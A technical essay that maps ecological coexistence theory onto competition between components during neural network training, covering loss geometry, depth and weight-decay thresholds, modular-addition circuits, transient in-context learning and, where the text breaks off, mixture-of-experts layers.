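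Peter Chesson's review *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000) distinguishes stabilising mechanisms from equalising ones, which reduce differences in average fitness. In the inequality, a lower ρ stabilises and a fitness ratio closer to one equalises. Most studies that use these ideas cite the review, but Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, trace the inequality to papers from 1975 and 1990.

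Measured overlaps and fitness ratios vary widely. Barabás and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.29 and an average fitness ratio of 1.5 for long-lived plants in five North American grasslands. Species with that overlap could coexist at fitness ratios up to 1/0.29, or about 3.4 (the review prints 4.76, which does not match its own formula). In laboratory phytoplankton, all but one of the ratios were below 1.3, but the overlaps ranged from 0.65 to 1.1, so only about half the species should coexist. When the overlap is above 1, at some fitness ratios neither species can invade the other, and the one that starts ahead wins.

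### Components as competing species

Suppose component i contributes a fixed pattern of outputs E_i, with one entry for each training example, multiplied by an amplitude u_i² that cannot be negative. The amplitudes need not add up to one. Let n_i = u_i², let y be the list of targets, and let the loss be ½|Σ n_i E_i − y|². Gradient flow on u_i gives

dn_i/dt = 4 n_i (E_i·y − Σ_j (E_i·E_j) n_j)

This is exactly the Lotka–Volterra equation at four times the speed, with b_i = E_i·y and a_ij = E_i·E_j. Berthier (2022), in *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks*, made the same identification but defined the amplitudes as u_i²/4, which removes the factor of four. Each component's fraction of the total amplitude then follows a replicator equation, by the same derivation that Taylor and Jonker used, although fitness now also depends on the total amplitude. Paik and Griffin (2023), in *Completely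 Integrable Replicator Dynamics Associated to Competitive Networks*, also describe Lotka–Volterra and replicator equations as closely related.

Substituting these dot products into the coexistence condition gives both quantities a geometric meaning. If E_i·E_j is positive, the niche overlap is

ρ = E_i·E_j / (|E_i||E_j|),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two output patterns. The fitness ratio becomes the ratio of the two components' alignments, where alignment means the cosine of the angle between a component's output and the target.

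If the target and the output patterns of A and B all have length one, and their alignments with the target are 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, then A alone has a loss of ½(1 − 0.81) = 0.095 and B alone has a loss of 0.32, each at its best amplitude. B persists if its overlap with A is below 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67 and dies out if the overlap is above that.

| | Overlap 0.5 | Overlap 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| B's growth rate when rare (divided by 4) | +0.15 | −0.12 |
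| Long-run amplitude of A | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Long-run amplitude of B | 0.2 | 0 |
| Long-run loss | 0.080 | 0.095 |

B's growth rate when rare is E_B·(y − 0.9E_A), the dot product of B's output with the error that A leaves. A component much worse than the resident can therefore still invade if its output has a positive dot product with the error the resident leaves.

Early growth is a poor sign that a component will persist. If both components start at an amplitude of one millionth and the overlap is 0.8, B first grows about 6,500-fold, to 0.0065, because A is still too small to limit it. Once A's amplitude passes 0.75, B shrinks towards zero.

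Berthier's theorems cover the opposite case, in which the dot product of every pair of components is negative or zero, so no two components compete. All amplitudes then rise throughout training, and if they start very small, the components become active one after another until all are active. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) describes similar step-by-step learning under much weaker assumptions about the data. Its analysis includes cases where the number of active components does not simply rise, as one would expect when components can exclude one another.

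An earlier translation, *Machine Learning as Ecology* (Howell, Cui and colleagues, 2019), treated training examples as the species. It studied support vector machines, which classify new points by comparing them with a few retained examples. In its equations, similar examples compete if they belong to the same class and help each other if they don't, and the survivors are the retained examples. The paper's algorithm admits a new example only if that example's invasion growth rate is positive. It separated handwritten fours from nines with 98.1 per cent accuracy, against 98.5 per cent for a standard support vector machine trained on all the examples. It makes some errors because it permanently discards examples that fail to invade, and a later arrival occasionally creates conditions in which one of them could have succeeded.

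Barabás and colleagues warn against treating overlap and fitness ratio as independent, since most changes to a species alter both. Here the geometry links them, since alignments of 0.9 and 0.6 restrict the overlap to between about 0.19 and 0.89.

This dependence matters most for components that are nearly alike. Barabás and colleagues show that when two species differ by a small amount δ in one trait, the weaker one's disadvantage is proportional to δ but the stabilising effect is proportional to δ², so very similar species are unlikely to coexist. Output patterns follow the same rule. If A has an alignment of 0.9 and B points one degree further from the target in the same plane, the ratio of their alignments is 0.991, which is less than their overlap of 0.9998, so B dies out. Gradient flow in this model removes slightly worse near-copies of a component but keeps much worse components that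 correct different errors.

### Convex losses: persistence without fixation

The same outcome follows for any mixture of two fixed components whose loss is convex in the shares, meaning that a straight line between two points on the loss curve never lies below the curve. Let L(s) be the loss when B's share is s. B is worse alone, so L(1) > L(0). By convexity, the slope at s = 1 is at least L(1) − L(0), which is positive, so moving a little share from B to A lowers the loss. A can therefore always invade B, and B can never fix.

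At the other end, s = 0, the slope can have either sign. If it is negative, B's share grows from a small value until it settles where the loss is lowest. If it is positive, B's share shrinks to zero from any starting value.

B's fitness minus A's is −L′(s), where s is B's share of the mixture. The slope of a convex loss never falls as s increases, so this difference never rises as B becomes more common. Convexity therefore rules out positive frequency dependence, and any curvature makes the dependence negative. With fixed average rewards, the loss is a straight line, so B has the same disadvantage at every share and nothing keeps it in the mixture.

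In the earlier mixture, A outputs 1, B outputs −2, and the loss is (1 − 3s)², where s is B's share. B's fitness exceeds A's by 6(1 − 3s), which is positive when B is rare and zero at s = 1/3. The shares therefore settle at 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, where the output and loss are both zero. Starting from a share of 0.001, B takes about 87 units of time to reach 0.3 under softmax gradient flow, compared with 1.5 under the replicator equation.

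Under squared error, the worse of two components always ends up with less than half the share. The loss curve is a parabola, which is symmetric about its lowest point, so that point lies closer to the end with the lower loss, where the better component has the whole share. Log loss lacks this symmetry, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

### Log loss and likelihood ratios

Language models learn from text by minimising log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they give to what actually comes next. Suppose a mixture averages the probabilities of A and B. For each training example, let r be the probability that B gives the correct answer divided by the probability that A gives it. With a share of s for B, the mixture's loss is A's loss minus the average of

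log(1 + s(r − 1))

over the training data. At s = 0 the slope is one minus the average of r. A rare B therefore invades if its average likelihood ratio to A is above one. B is worse alone if the average of log r is negative. Both can hold at once, because a few high ratios raise the average of r much more than they raise the average of log r.

For example, let r be 3 on half the data and 0.1 on the other half. The average ratio is 1.55, so B invades. The average log ratio is ½(log 3 + log 0.1) = −0.60, so B alone would be worse than A by 0.60 nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. The mixture is best when

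2/(1 + 2s) = 0.9/(1 − 0.9s),

which gives s = 1.1/3.6, or about 31 per cent. The mixture's loss is then 0.08 nats lower than A's.

| B's likelihood ratio to A | Average ratio | Extra loss of B alone (nats) | B's long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 on half the data, 0.1 on half | 1.55 | 0.60 | 31% |
| 200 on 1%, 0.01 on 99% | 2.01 | 4.51 | 0.5% |
| 1.5 on 95%, one millionth on 5% | 1.43 | 0.31 | 85% |
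| 1.5 on half, 0.1 on half | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0% |

In the second row, B is a specialist that is useless on almost all of the data but still keeps a small share. The third row is closer to a takeover. B is better than A on most examples, but its few failures are so severe that it is worse overall. It still grows from a small share to 85 per cent. A keeps the other 15 per cent because without it the mixture would give the difficult examples almost no probability.

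B's share can come arbitrarily close to one if its failures are rare and severe enough, but it never reaches one while B remains worse alone. An experiment that counts any share above 99 per cent as fixation could therefore mistakenly record a worse component as fixed. Conversely, A can invade B whenever the average of log r is negative, because the average of 1/r is then above one.

A worse component B can invade only if the resident A's predictions are wrong, because when A matches the true distribution of the data, the average of r cannot exceed one for any B.

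The test also depends on how often the mixture chooses between its components. Suppose it chooses once per ten-token document, like a model that keeps one policy throughout an answer, and each token's ratio is independently 3 or 0.1 with equal probability. Ratios multiply, so the average over documents is 1.55¹⁰, or about 80, even though B alone is 6.0 nats worse per document. B beats A on only about 17 per cent of documents. Its growth relies on a minority of documents with very high ratios, so it would be irregular with small batches.

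Some mixtures average the networks' raw scores and then convert the result to probabilities, instead of averaging the probabilities. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) analyses both methods for ensembles, groups of networks with combined predictions. With score averaging, the loss is still convex in the shares, but the test for invasion changes. Differentiating at s = 0 shows that B invades if its extra loss is smaller than the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from A to B, which measures how far B's predictions differ from A's.

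If each question has two possible answers, A might give the correct one a probability of 0.3 on half the data and 0.7 on the other half, while B gives it 0.9 and 0.07, respectively. The likelihood ratios are again 3 and 0.1. The divergence averages 1.15 nats, which is more than B's extra loss of 0.60, so B invades under score averaging as well.

### More than two components

The two-species formula does not extend directly to larger communities, and Barabás and colleagues give several examples in which testing invasions one species at a time gives the wrong answer about coexistence. In rock-paper-scissors competition, each species can invade another, yet all three may swing ever closer to extinction. In another example, three species coexist stably, but if one is removed, only one of the other two survives. Depending on which one it is, the survivor can prevent the removed species from returning.

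These two failures require two species to affect each other unequally (a_jk ≠ a_kj). Under a shared squared loss, a_jk and a_kj both equal the dot product E_j·E_k, so neither failure can occur.

In a third example, species affect each other equally. Three species are evenly spaced along a trait axis, with distance δ between neighbors, and competition between two species at distance d is exp(−d⁴). For small δ, every species has a negative invasion growth rate, even though each limits itself more than it limits any other. No three output patterns could reproduce these competition values, because the squared length of E_1 − 2E_2 + E_3 would have to be negative (−0.78 at δ = 0.5).

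For a convex shared loss, the invasion test works with any number of components. To test component i, we start with the best mix of the other components and check whether giving i a small share would lower the loss. If it would, the best mix of all components must include i. If it would raise the loss, the mix without i is already the best one, because the loss is convex. *Permanence via invasion graphs* proves a related result for ecological models in which no chain of invasions leads back to the community where it began. A shared loss prevents such loops because every successful invasion lowers it.

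The test identifies the best mix, but softmax training must also reach it. Under squared error, the stationary-loss theorem of Xu and colleagues guarantees that it will once the loss is below that of every suboptimal mix where training could come to rest. If each component's output is treated as a point, the outputs of the possible mixes fill the smallest convex shape containing all the points, such as a triangle for three points in a plane. The best output is the point in this shape nearest the target. The faces of a triangle are its corners, its edges and the triangle itself. The theorem also shows that the share of every component outside the smallest face containing the best output goes to zero in the limit, a result called face selection.

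A component on the chosen face may end up with no share, because several mixes may produce the same output. The theorem requires every component to start with a positive share, and it does not guarantee that the loss ever falls far enough.

Face selection can eliminate the best single component. In one example, the target is (0, −0.2), and components A, B and C output (0, 0.5), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The squared error is 0.49 for A alone and 1.04 for B or C alone, but an equal mix of B and C outputs (0, 0) and has an error of 0.04. No mix gets closer to the target, and this one lies on the edge between B and C, which excludes A. The next-best mix where training could rest, 72 per cent A and 28 per cent B or C, has an error of 0.392. Equal starting shares give an error of 0.134, which is already below 0.392, so the theorem applies from the start. A's share goes to zero, and B and C end with half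 each.

The same happens if A starts with 98 per cent and B and C have 1 per cent each. By symmetry, B and C grow together, and A's share falls until the error drops below 0.392 and the theorem applies. A, which has the lowest standalone loss, then disappears, and the two worse components replace it without any load-balancing rule or change in the data. This does not contradict the no-takeover argument, because B and C together have a lower loss than A, and neither approaches a share of one.

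### Ensembles whose members are weak alone

When the components can learn, unlike the fixed ones considered so far, training on the loss of their combined output can also make them individually worse. Jeffares and colleagues compared training an ensemble's networks independently, with each minimising its own loss, and training them jointly to minimise the loss of their averaged prediction, which is also the quantity that matters at test time.

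Joint training gave lower combined accuracy than independent training for all eight network designs that Jeffares and colleagues tried on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset. The gap was smallest for three ResNet-34 networks, whose combined accuracy was 73.1 per cent after independent training and 68.9 per cent after joint training. It was largest for five SqueezeNet networks, at 56.3 and 42.7 per cent. The individual networks also performed poorly after joint training.

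Jeffares and colleagues propose learner collusion as the explanation, and it resembles the mixture of 1 and −2. They define an ensemble's diversity as the average loss of its members minus the loss of the ensemble. For squared error, this is the variance of the members' predictions around their average. The mixture of two thirds A and one third B has an average individual loss of 2 and a combined loss of 0, so its diversity is 2. Joint training can raise diversity by shifting some members' predictions up and others' down, without the members learning anything about the task. If two equally weighted members output 10 and −10 and the target is 0, each member's loss is 100 but the ensemble's loss is 0.

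Jeffares and colleagues looked for signs of such shifts in four regression datasets, using a setting β that moved training gradually from independent (β = 0) to joint (β = 1). Diversity stayed fairly low for most values of β and rose sharply near 1, often well above the ensemble's own error. At β = 1, subtracting a constant from each member's predictions, with the constants chosen to keep the ensemble's output the same, typically removed about half of the diversity. Much of the disagreement was therefore a fixed offset that did not depend on the example. Removing random members at test time also raised the error far more near β = 1 than elsewhere.

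The ensemble weights in these experiments were fixed, so no member could gain share from another. The results show that a shared loss can produce weak, mutually dependent components, but not that such components would win a competition for share. The jointly trained members also worked together poorly on new data. On two standard image datasets, the gap between test and training loss was larger after joint training than after independent training. But the extra diversity barely changed the test error on one of the four regression datasets, which was drawn from Facebook.

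Jeffares and colleagues also tried to prevent collusion by randomly leaving out 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the members in each training batch, so that no member could depend on another particular member. This reduced diversity, as intended, but did not improve the ensemble, because each member now trained on less data and was weaker for that reason instead.

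## When a head start lets a worse component win

Under a convex shared loss, a worse component can persist beside a better one but cannot drive it out. Other losses can produce positive frequency dependence, where a component's fitness rises with its share. If this effect is strong enough, training is bistable, meaning that it has two stable outcomes and the starting shares determine which one it reaches. A worse component can then win if it starts with a large enough lead.

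### A game with two stable outcomes

Suppose the members of a population meet in random pairs. Two of type A earn 3 each, two of type B earn 2 each, and a mixed pair earns nothing. A is therefore the better type by the standalone measure. If B's share is s, type A earns 3(1 − s) on average and type B earns 2s, so the replicator equation becomes

ds/dt = s(1 − s)(5s − 3)

B's share grows to 1 if it starts above 0.6, even at 0.61, and shrinks to 0 if it starts below 0.6, even at 0.59.

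| Share of B | Fitness of A | Fitness of B | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.97 | 0.02 | 2.94 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.98 | 1.96 |

Neither type can invade from a small share. A is the better type, but it spreads only when its share is above 0.4, so it can never displace an established population of B.

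Gradient ascent on the average payoff has the same threshold. For example, suppose a model draws a component twice, once to encode a message and once to decode it, and earns a reward only if the two draws match. Its expected reward is 3(1 − s)² + 2s², which is lowest at s = 0.6. Training raises the reward towards 3 if s starts below 0.6 and towards 2 if it starts above. B still can't take over when it starts rare, because the run already earns nearly 3 and a takeover would lower the reward to 2.

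The worse B is, the bigger the lead it needs. If two Bs earned 2.9 each, the threshold would be 0.51, and if they earned 0.3 each, it would be 0.91. The starting shares affect the outcome only when components in a mixed pair earn less than those in a pair of Bs. If components in a mixed pair earned between 2 and 3 each, A would win from any start. If they earned more than 3, the two types would coexist, as with components that cancel each other's errors.

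An early lead also grows in softmax mixtures with equal rewards. There, the update rule causes the growth and fitness stays constant, whereas in this game fitness changes.

### How depth favours components that are already large

Few real components have to match each other as strictly as the encoder and decoder above. But the parts within a component often do, because a signal that passes through several layers is multiplied by a weight in each. Let a component's amplitude a be the product of D weights that all start at the same value w, and let r be its pull, the rate at which the loss falls as a increases. By the chain rule, each weight grows at the rate r w^(D−1), so the amplitude grows at

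da/dt = D r a^(2−2/D)

With D = 2, growth is proportional to a, as in the Lotka–Volterra equations, so the relative growth rate does not depend on size. With D = 3, growth is proportional to a^(4/3), so a component eight times as large has twice the relative growth rate. As D increases, the exponent approaches 2.

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, found this exponent in networks that multiply N matrices together. The components in these networks are the singular values of the product, which measure the strengths of its independent patterns. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) derived a full equation for a related model, in which a singular value σ with target σ* grows at the rate σ^(2−2/N)(σ* − σ).

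The advantage of size can help a network recover missing data. Arora and colleagues hid most of the entries of 100 × 100 matrices built from five or ten patterns, then trained networks to fill them in. When few entries were visible, networks with three or four factors reconstructed the rest much better than networks with two, because the extra factors kept weak, spurious patterns small.

Depth can also change which component grows first. Suppose A has a pull of 1 and starting weights of 0.10, while B has a pull of only 0.8 but starts with weights of 0.13. With constant pulls, the times to reach an amplitude of one are:

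| Weights per component | A | B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.6 | A |
| 3 | 9.0 | 8.4 | B |

With two weights, the time is log(1/w)/r, so if both components start small enough, the difference in pull matters more than any fixed ratio between their starting weights. With three weights, the time is (1/w − 1)/r, so B's 30 per cent head start outweighs its weaker pull no matter how small both starting weights are.

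*Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) describes singular values that grow slowly until they reach "a critical threshold" and then grow quickly. Without weight decay, a component with a positive pull keeps growing at any size, even below this threshold, so a better component that starts late can still invade.

### Weight decay turns slow growth into a barrier

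With weight decay of strength α, the weights change at

dw/dt = r w^(D−1) − αw

A component grows only if r w^(D−2) exceeds α. With D = 2, its size drops out, and the component grows whenever its pull is greater than α. With D = 3 or more, a small component shrinks even if a larger version of it would lower the loss. For a pull of 1 and α = 0.01, the thresholds are:

| Weights per component | Smallest weight that grows | Smallest amplitude that grows |
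|---|---|---|
| 2 | No threshold | No threshold |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.001 |

Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect. *Resultant Tools for Parametric Polynomial Systems with Application to Mathematical Biology* (2022) explains that a population with this effect dies out unless it is large enough to benefit from cooperation. *Towards a Scientific Method for Dynamical Systems* (2020) gives the usual equation, which has two stable rest points, at extinction and at a maximum size, and an unstable one at a critical size between them.

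Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, proved that the threshold depends on depth in the same way in whole networks. They studied linear networks with weight decay, random noise in the hidden neurons and a single output. With one hidden layer (two layers of weights), the point where every weight is zero is either the best solution or a saddle, a flat point from which the loss falls in some direction. With two or more hidden layers, this point is always a local minimum, even when much better solutions exist.

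Common initialisation methods start the weights roughly 1/√width from zero. Ziyin and colleagues point out that on tasks with a weak signal, this can be close enough for training to collapse to zero. With strong weight decay, ResNet18, a standard image classifier, also fell to the performance of a model that had learned nothing. But with enough decay the zero solution becomes the best one, so that result alone does not show a threshold.

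The barrier can let a worse component exclude a better one. In the earlier pair of output patterns, A has an alignment of 0.9 with the target, B has an alignment of 0.6, and their overlap is 0.8. With two weights per component and little weight decay, A excludes B whatever their starting weights. In this example, each component instead has three weights, α is 0.01, and B's weights start at 0.1 and A's at 0.015.

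Without B, A's weights would grow, because A's pull would be 0.9 and the weights start above the resulting threshold of 0.01/0.9, or 0.011. But they grow so slowly that they are still below 0.017 when B nears its full amplitude of 0.59. By then B has reduced A's pull to 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.59 = 0.43, which raises A's threshold to 0.023. A's weights then shrink, and only B remains. The final loss, including the weight penalty, is 0.33, compared with the 0.11 that A alone would have reached.

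B is worse by any standalone measure, yet it wins permanently. It began with 99.7 per cent of the combined amplitude, so it did not invade. The calculation also explains why head starts can matter in Varma and colleagues' model of circuit efficiency when κ is above 2, since κ corresponds to the number of weights D.

The optimiser can remove the threshold. AdamW rescales the gradient but not the weight decay, so if the gradient is steady and the pull is positive, a weight changes by about η(1 − αw) per step and grows even when it is tiny. This holds until the gradient becomes so small that the stabilising constant in Adam's denominator matters. If the weight penalty is instead part of the loss, Adam rescales its gradient along with the rest, and the threshold remains. Plain gradient descent with weight decay is therefore better suited to finding permanent exclusion than the AdamW runs that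 make up most of the literature.

### Why simpler solutions come first

A component can also get a head start because it is simpler to build. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) defines a simple solution as one that needs few units, where a unit is a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. When training starts from small weights, the loss often stays flat for a long time, drops sharply and then flattens again. The paper's theory explains why the solution tends to gain only one or a few units at each drop.

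If a narrow network is at a rest point, where its gradient is zero, a wider network can compute the same function by setting its extra units to zero or by splitting an existing unit's contribution between identical copies. The wider network is then at a rest point too, usually a saddle. Gradient flow preserves these arrangements, because identical units receive identical gradients and, in many architectures, a unit with zero weights stays at zero. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for part of its training.

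The third step is that, near a saddle, some parts of the network grow much faster than others, so the network leaves the saddle with only one or a few extra effective units and moves toward the next one. Zhang and colleagues found two causes of this difference in speed.

In a two-layer linear network, the data determine which component wins. Each component's weights grow exponentially, at a rate set by how strongly its input pattern predicts the outputs. If all the weights start at about 0.001 and the second pattern is half as strong as the first, the second component's weights have reached only about 0.03 by the time the first's reach 1.

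When a unit's output depends on the square of its input weights, as in linear self-attention, the units' starting sizes determine which one wins. The simplest example is dv/dt = v², which Zhang and colleagues call a "rich-get-richer process". If two units start at 0.0010 and 0.0009, the first reaches 1 at time 999, when the second is still at 0.0089, so an 11 per cent lead has grown to a 112-fold lead. The same equation governs a component with three equal weights.

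Zhang and colleagues tested the distinction in simulations. Adding units barely changed training in linear networks but shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention, because the largest starting values are closer together when there are more units. Making all the patterns in the data equally strong removed the later plateaus in linear networks but not in self-attention. Larger starting weights shortened the plateaus in both.

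A simple solution can thus dominate early even if a more complex one would have a much lower loss. Its lead is normally temporary, because the simple solution sits at a saddle and the missing units eventually grow. By the same calculation as above, weight decay could make the lead permanent if each missing unit needs three or more small weights to grow together. Zhang and colleagues did not study that case. Their analysis of training speed covers two-layer networks with small starting weights, and they only conjecture that it extends to deeper ones. Networks with tanh neurons do not fit the pattern in general.

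### Fourier circles: head starts among equals

The most direct experimental evidence of head starts comes from the Fourier circles in networks that learn modular addition. Ding and colleagues asked whether the starting weights predict which circles survive training. Their networks learned addition modulo 59, which allows 29 possible circles. Each network used 128 numbers to represent each input and had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They trained on 80 per cent of the data with AdamW and a strong weight decay of 0.5.

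For each of ten starting embeddings (the table of numbers that represents the inputs), Ding and colleagues ran 50 trials, varying the rest of the network and the dataset. The larger a circle's starting signal, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. They then changed the signal of only one frequency. Its circle survived in nearly every run when the signal was far above the average, and rarely when it was far below. A larger starting signal therefore probably causes survival, rather than merely reflecting some other advantage.

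The change in a circle's signal over the first few training steps also helped to predict survival. A linear classifier using both measures was 83.8 per cent accurate. That number is hard to interpret without a baseline, because if three to five of the 29 circles survive, a classifier that always predicts death is right 83 to 90 per cent of the time. Unless the classifier's data contained similar numbers of survivors and losers, the intervention on starting size is much stronger evidence.

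More circles survived when Ding and colleagues enlarged the embedding from 16 to 128 numbers per input, and fewer survived when they increased weight decay. Without weight decay, all the circles survived but the network failed to generalise. Ding and colleagues compare embedding size to the resources in an ecosystem and weight decay to the limits on those resources.

The circles also depend on one another. The trained networks needed three circles to do the task, but three is not a strict minimum. When Ding and colleagues started training with only the two circles that were strongest at the end of an earlier run, the network reached a test loss of about 10⁻⁷ using just those two. When they started with two randomly chosen circles, at least three were present by the end. When they started with only the strongest circle, others grew back from zero and four survived. A circle with no starting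 signal can therefore recover, which does not fit a strict extinction threshold. AdamW may be part of the reason, since it removes the threshold in the simple model above, but Ding and colleagues did not test other optimisers.

They also tried to model the circles' rise and fall with equations. A Lotka–Volterra model with a term for every pair of circles fitted the measured growth rates almost perfectly, but it had so many free parameters that its errors built up quickly when they used it to calculate whole paths. A linear equation, dx/dt = Ax + b, fitted the paths well, even when they forced most of its coefficients to zero. Some of the remaining coefficients were positive, so some pairs of circles increased each other's growth.

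Ding and colleagues fitted the equation only to the first 1,000 of 30,000 steps, because after that weight decay accounted for nearly all the change. A linear equation also cannot explain why different starts lead to different survivors, because it has only one rest point unless A is singular, and a bistable system needs at least two stable ones. The good fit describes the paths within a run, but it is not evidence against positive frequency dependence.

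He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, traced the head start to individual neurons. They trained two-layer networks with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23, using all 529 pairs of numbers. Each neuron began with a random mix of 11 frequencies and ended with one. For each frequency, let u be its magnitude in the neuron's input weights, v its magnitude in the output weights and φ the mismatch between their phases. With small starting weights and neurons that square their input, He and colleagues derived

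du/dt ≈ 2m u v cos φ and dv/dt ≈ m u² cos φ

where m is the modulus, 23 here. The mismatch φ shrinks towards zero, and it shrinks faster as the magnitudes grow. Better alignment therefore speeds up growth, and growth speeds up alignment.

These equations keep u² − 2v² constant, so once the magnitudes have grown well beyond their starting values, u² is close to 2v² and v grows at about 2m v² cos φ, which is the rich-get-richer equation again. Of two aligned frequencies, the one with the larger starting magnitude grows far larger than the other, as He and colleagues found in simulations. Their proof covers the case where all frequencies start with the same magnitude, and shows that the frequency with the smallest phase mismatch then dominates the neuron with high probability.

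At this stage the frequencies grow independently and do not yet suppress one another. Later, in runs with three quarters of the data and a weight decay of 2, the strongest frequency in each neuron kept growing after the network had memorised its training data, while weight decay removed the others.

Neither study shows a worse component beating a better one. Both moduli, 59 and 23, are prime, so relabelling the numbers can turn any circle into any other, and every frequency is equally good on the full set of sums. A random training set disturbs this symmetry only slightly. The experiments show that a head start can determine which of several nearly equal components wins, but not how large a difference in quality it could overcome.

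In the networks that He and colleagues trained on the full dataset, different neurons settled on different frequencies, and all 11 were still present at the end. In networks they built by hand, with 128 neurons and a fixed weight scale, the loss fell from 1.64 with one frequency to 0.60 with two, 0.03 with four and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. So although being common gives a frequency an advantage within a neuron, adding a missing frequency lowers the loss of the network as a whole.

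### In-context learning: an early leader that fades

A stronger test needs competitors that differ in quality. Language models can answer a question using examples in the prompt (in-context learning) or information stored in their weights during training. When both methods work, in-context learning sometimes appears first and later disappears. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2025) examines why.

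They trained a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, which they expanded to 12,800 training classes with 20 images each. Each sequence contained two images with their labels, followed by a third image to label, which always belonged to the same class as one of the first two. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either find the matching image and copy its label or remember the class's label.

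Singh and colleagues tested which method dominated by swapping the two labels in test sequences. A network that copies the label from the matching image (in-context learning) then gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the original. In-context learning dominated early. Both methods were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and memory dominated after that. But the final method still needed the prompt, because the network found the remembered label among the two in the prompt and copied it. When the correct label was missing from the prompt, the network gave almost no correct answers. Singh and colleagues call this method context-constrained in-weights learning.

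The two methods share most of their components. In both, second-layer heads find a label and copy it to the output. During the switch, first-layer heads stop attending mainly to the previous item and attend to their own position instead. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, the network behaved almost as it had with its original weights, except at the very start of training.

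This sharing helps in-context learning emerge. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels between sequences, so that only in-context learning could work, a new network stayed on a plateau for a long time. With a second layer taken from the end of the original run, it learned quickly. To rule out that earlier in-context learning had shaped that layer, they trained another network on data that only the memory method could solve. Its second layer also enabled in-context learning, but only if they took it after between 9.8 and 31.5 million training sequences.

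If the memory method had fully formed before Singh and colleagues switched to data that allowed both methods, in-context learning never appeared. Training favours the memory method in the long run, so this is not a case of a worse component keeping out a better one.

In-context learning leads temporarily because it develops faster than the competing method. It is the worse method only when both are complete, and the competing method is still forming while in-context learning dominates. The early lead therefore does not show that a method can take over while its standalone loss is higher.

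Singh and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a toy model of four vectors. In-context learning requires a, b and c to match their targets, and the memory method requires d, b and c to match theirs. The model multiplies the two methods' errors, so completing either one is nearly enough, and adds a penalty for having a and d together. A constant of 0.1 added to the in-context error makes the memory method better in the end, but that method is slower to learn because d has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20 each. In simulations, in-context learning formed first and then faded. Without the constant, the two methods are equally good, and in-context learning formed first and stayed because of its head start.

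The toy model also shows why the better method can grow back from zero. From scratch, it needs three vectors to develop together, and the product of three small factors grows slowly. But once in-context learning has built b and c, only d is missing. With d set to zero, its gradient is −2 × 0.1 × |b|²|c|² times the target for d, which is not zero, so d starts to grow immediately. Sharing b and c therefore removes the threshold that could have protected in-context learning. This suggests that a worse component should be hardest to displace when it shares no parts with the better one.

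According to the model, in-context learning would last if it were as good as its rival. Singh and colleagues tested this by making the matching image in the prompt identical to the one to be labelled, which makes matching easier. In-context learning then persisted. It also persisted in a 12-layer transformer with the same change, although there it had not completely faded even without the change. The result also depends on the data and the architecture. With only 1,600 classes of five images each, in-context learning never emerged in the small network. In one variant with extra processing layers, it disappeared and then returned.

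*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) later found the same rise and decline in a task with five classes and 30 labelled examples per prompt, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found it on Omniglot with eight labelled images per sequence. The 2026 paper compared an ordinary transformer with one that gains layers during training and one that reuses the same layers several times. Both alternatives favoured in-context learning, but the one that reused layers was sometimes worse at storing labels in its weights.

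*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reduced a similar competition to a few numbers. It studied a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, trained to complete pairs of symbols. The theory confines the weights to 28 directions, and training concentrated on four of them. Three together produced in-context learning, and the fourth stored each symbol's usual partner. Training only these four gave similar results. In this task, only in-context learning works on the rare part of the data, so the two methods partly cover different examples.

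A head start does not always let one method take over. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) analyses a network that predicts the next state in a random sequence. Early in training, its output is approximately a mixture of two rules: one predicts that the last state will repeat, and the other predicts each state according to how common it is. The equation for the growth of the repeating rule's share, w, contains a negative term proportional to 1/(1 − w), which grows without bound as w approaches one. The repeating rule can therefore never take the whole share, however large its head start, because the network would then give almost no probability to any change of state.

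## Mixture-of-experts models, where components learn while they compete

Most of the components discussed so far had fixed outputs. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts learn while the router changes their shares, so an expert can improve because its share is large.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one block of a Transformer with many networks, the experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token (a word or part of a word). The router multiplies the token's features by a matrix of weights to get one score per expert. It keeps the k highest scores, turns them into shares with a softmax, and gives every other expert a share of zero. The layer runs only the chosen experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by share. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model, has 128 experts per layer and runs 8 for each token, so each token uses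 only 3.3 billion of the model's 30.5 billion parameters.

Many systems also limit how many tokens an expert may take from each batch. With a capacity factor of 1.25, the limit is 1.25 times the average load, and the layer drops any assignments above it.

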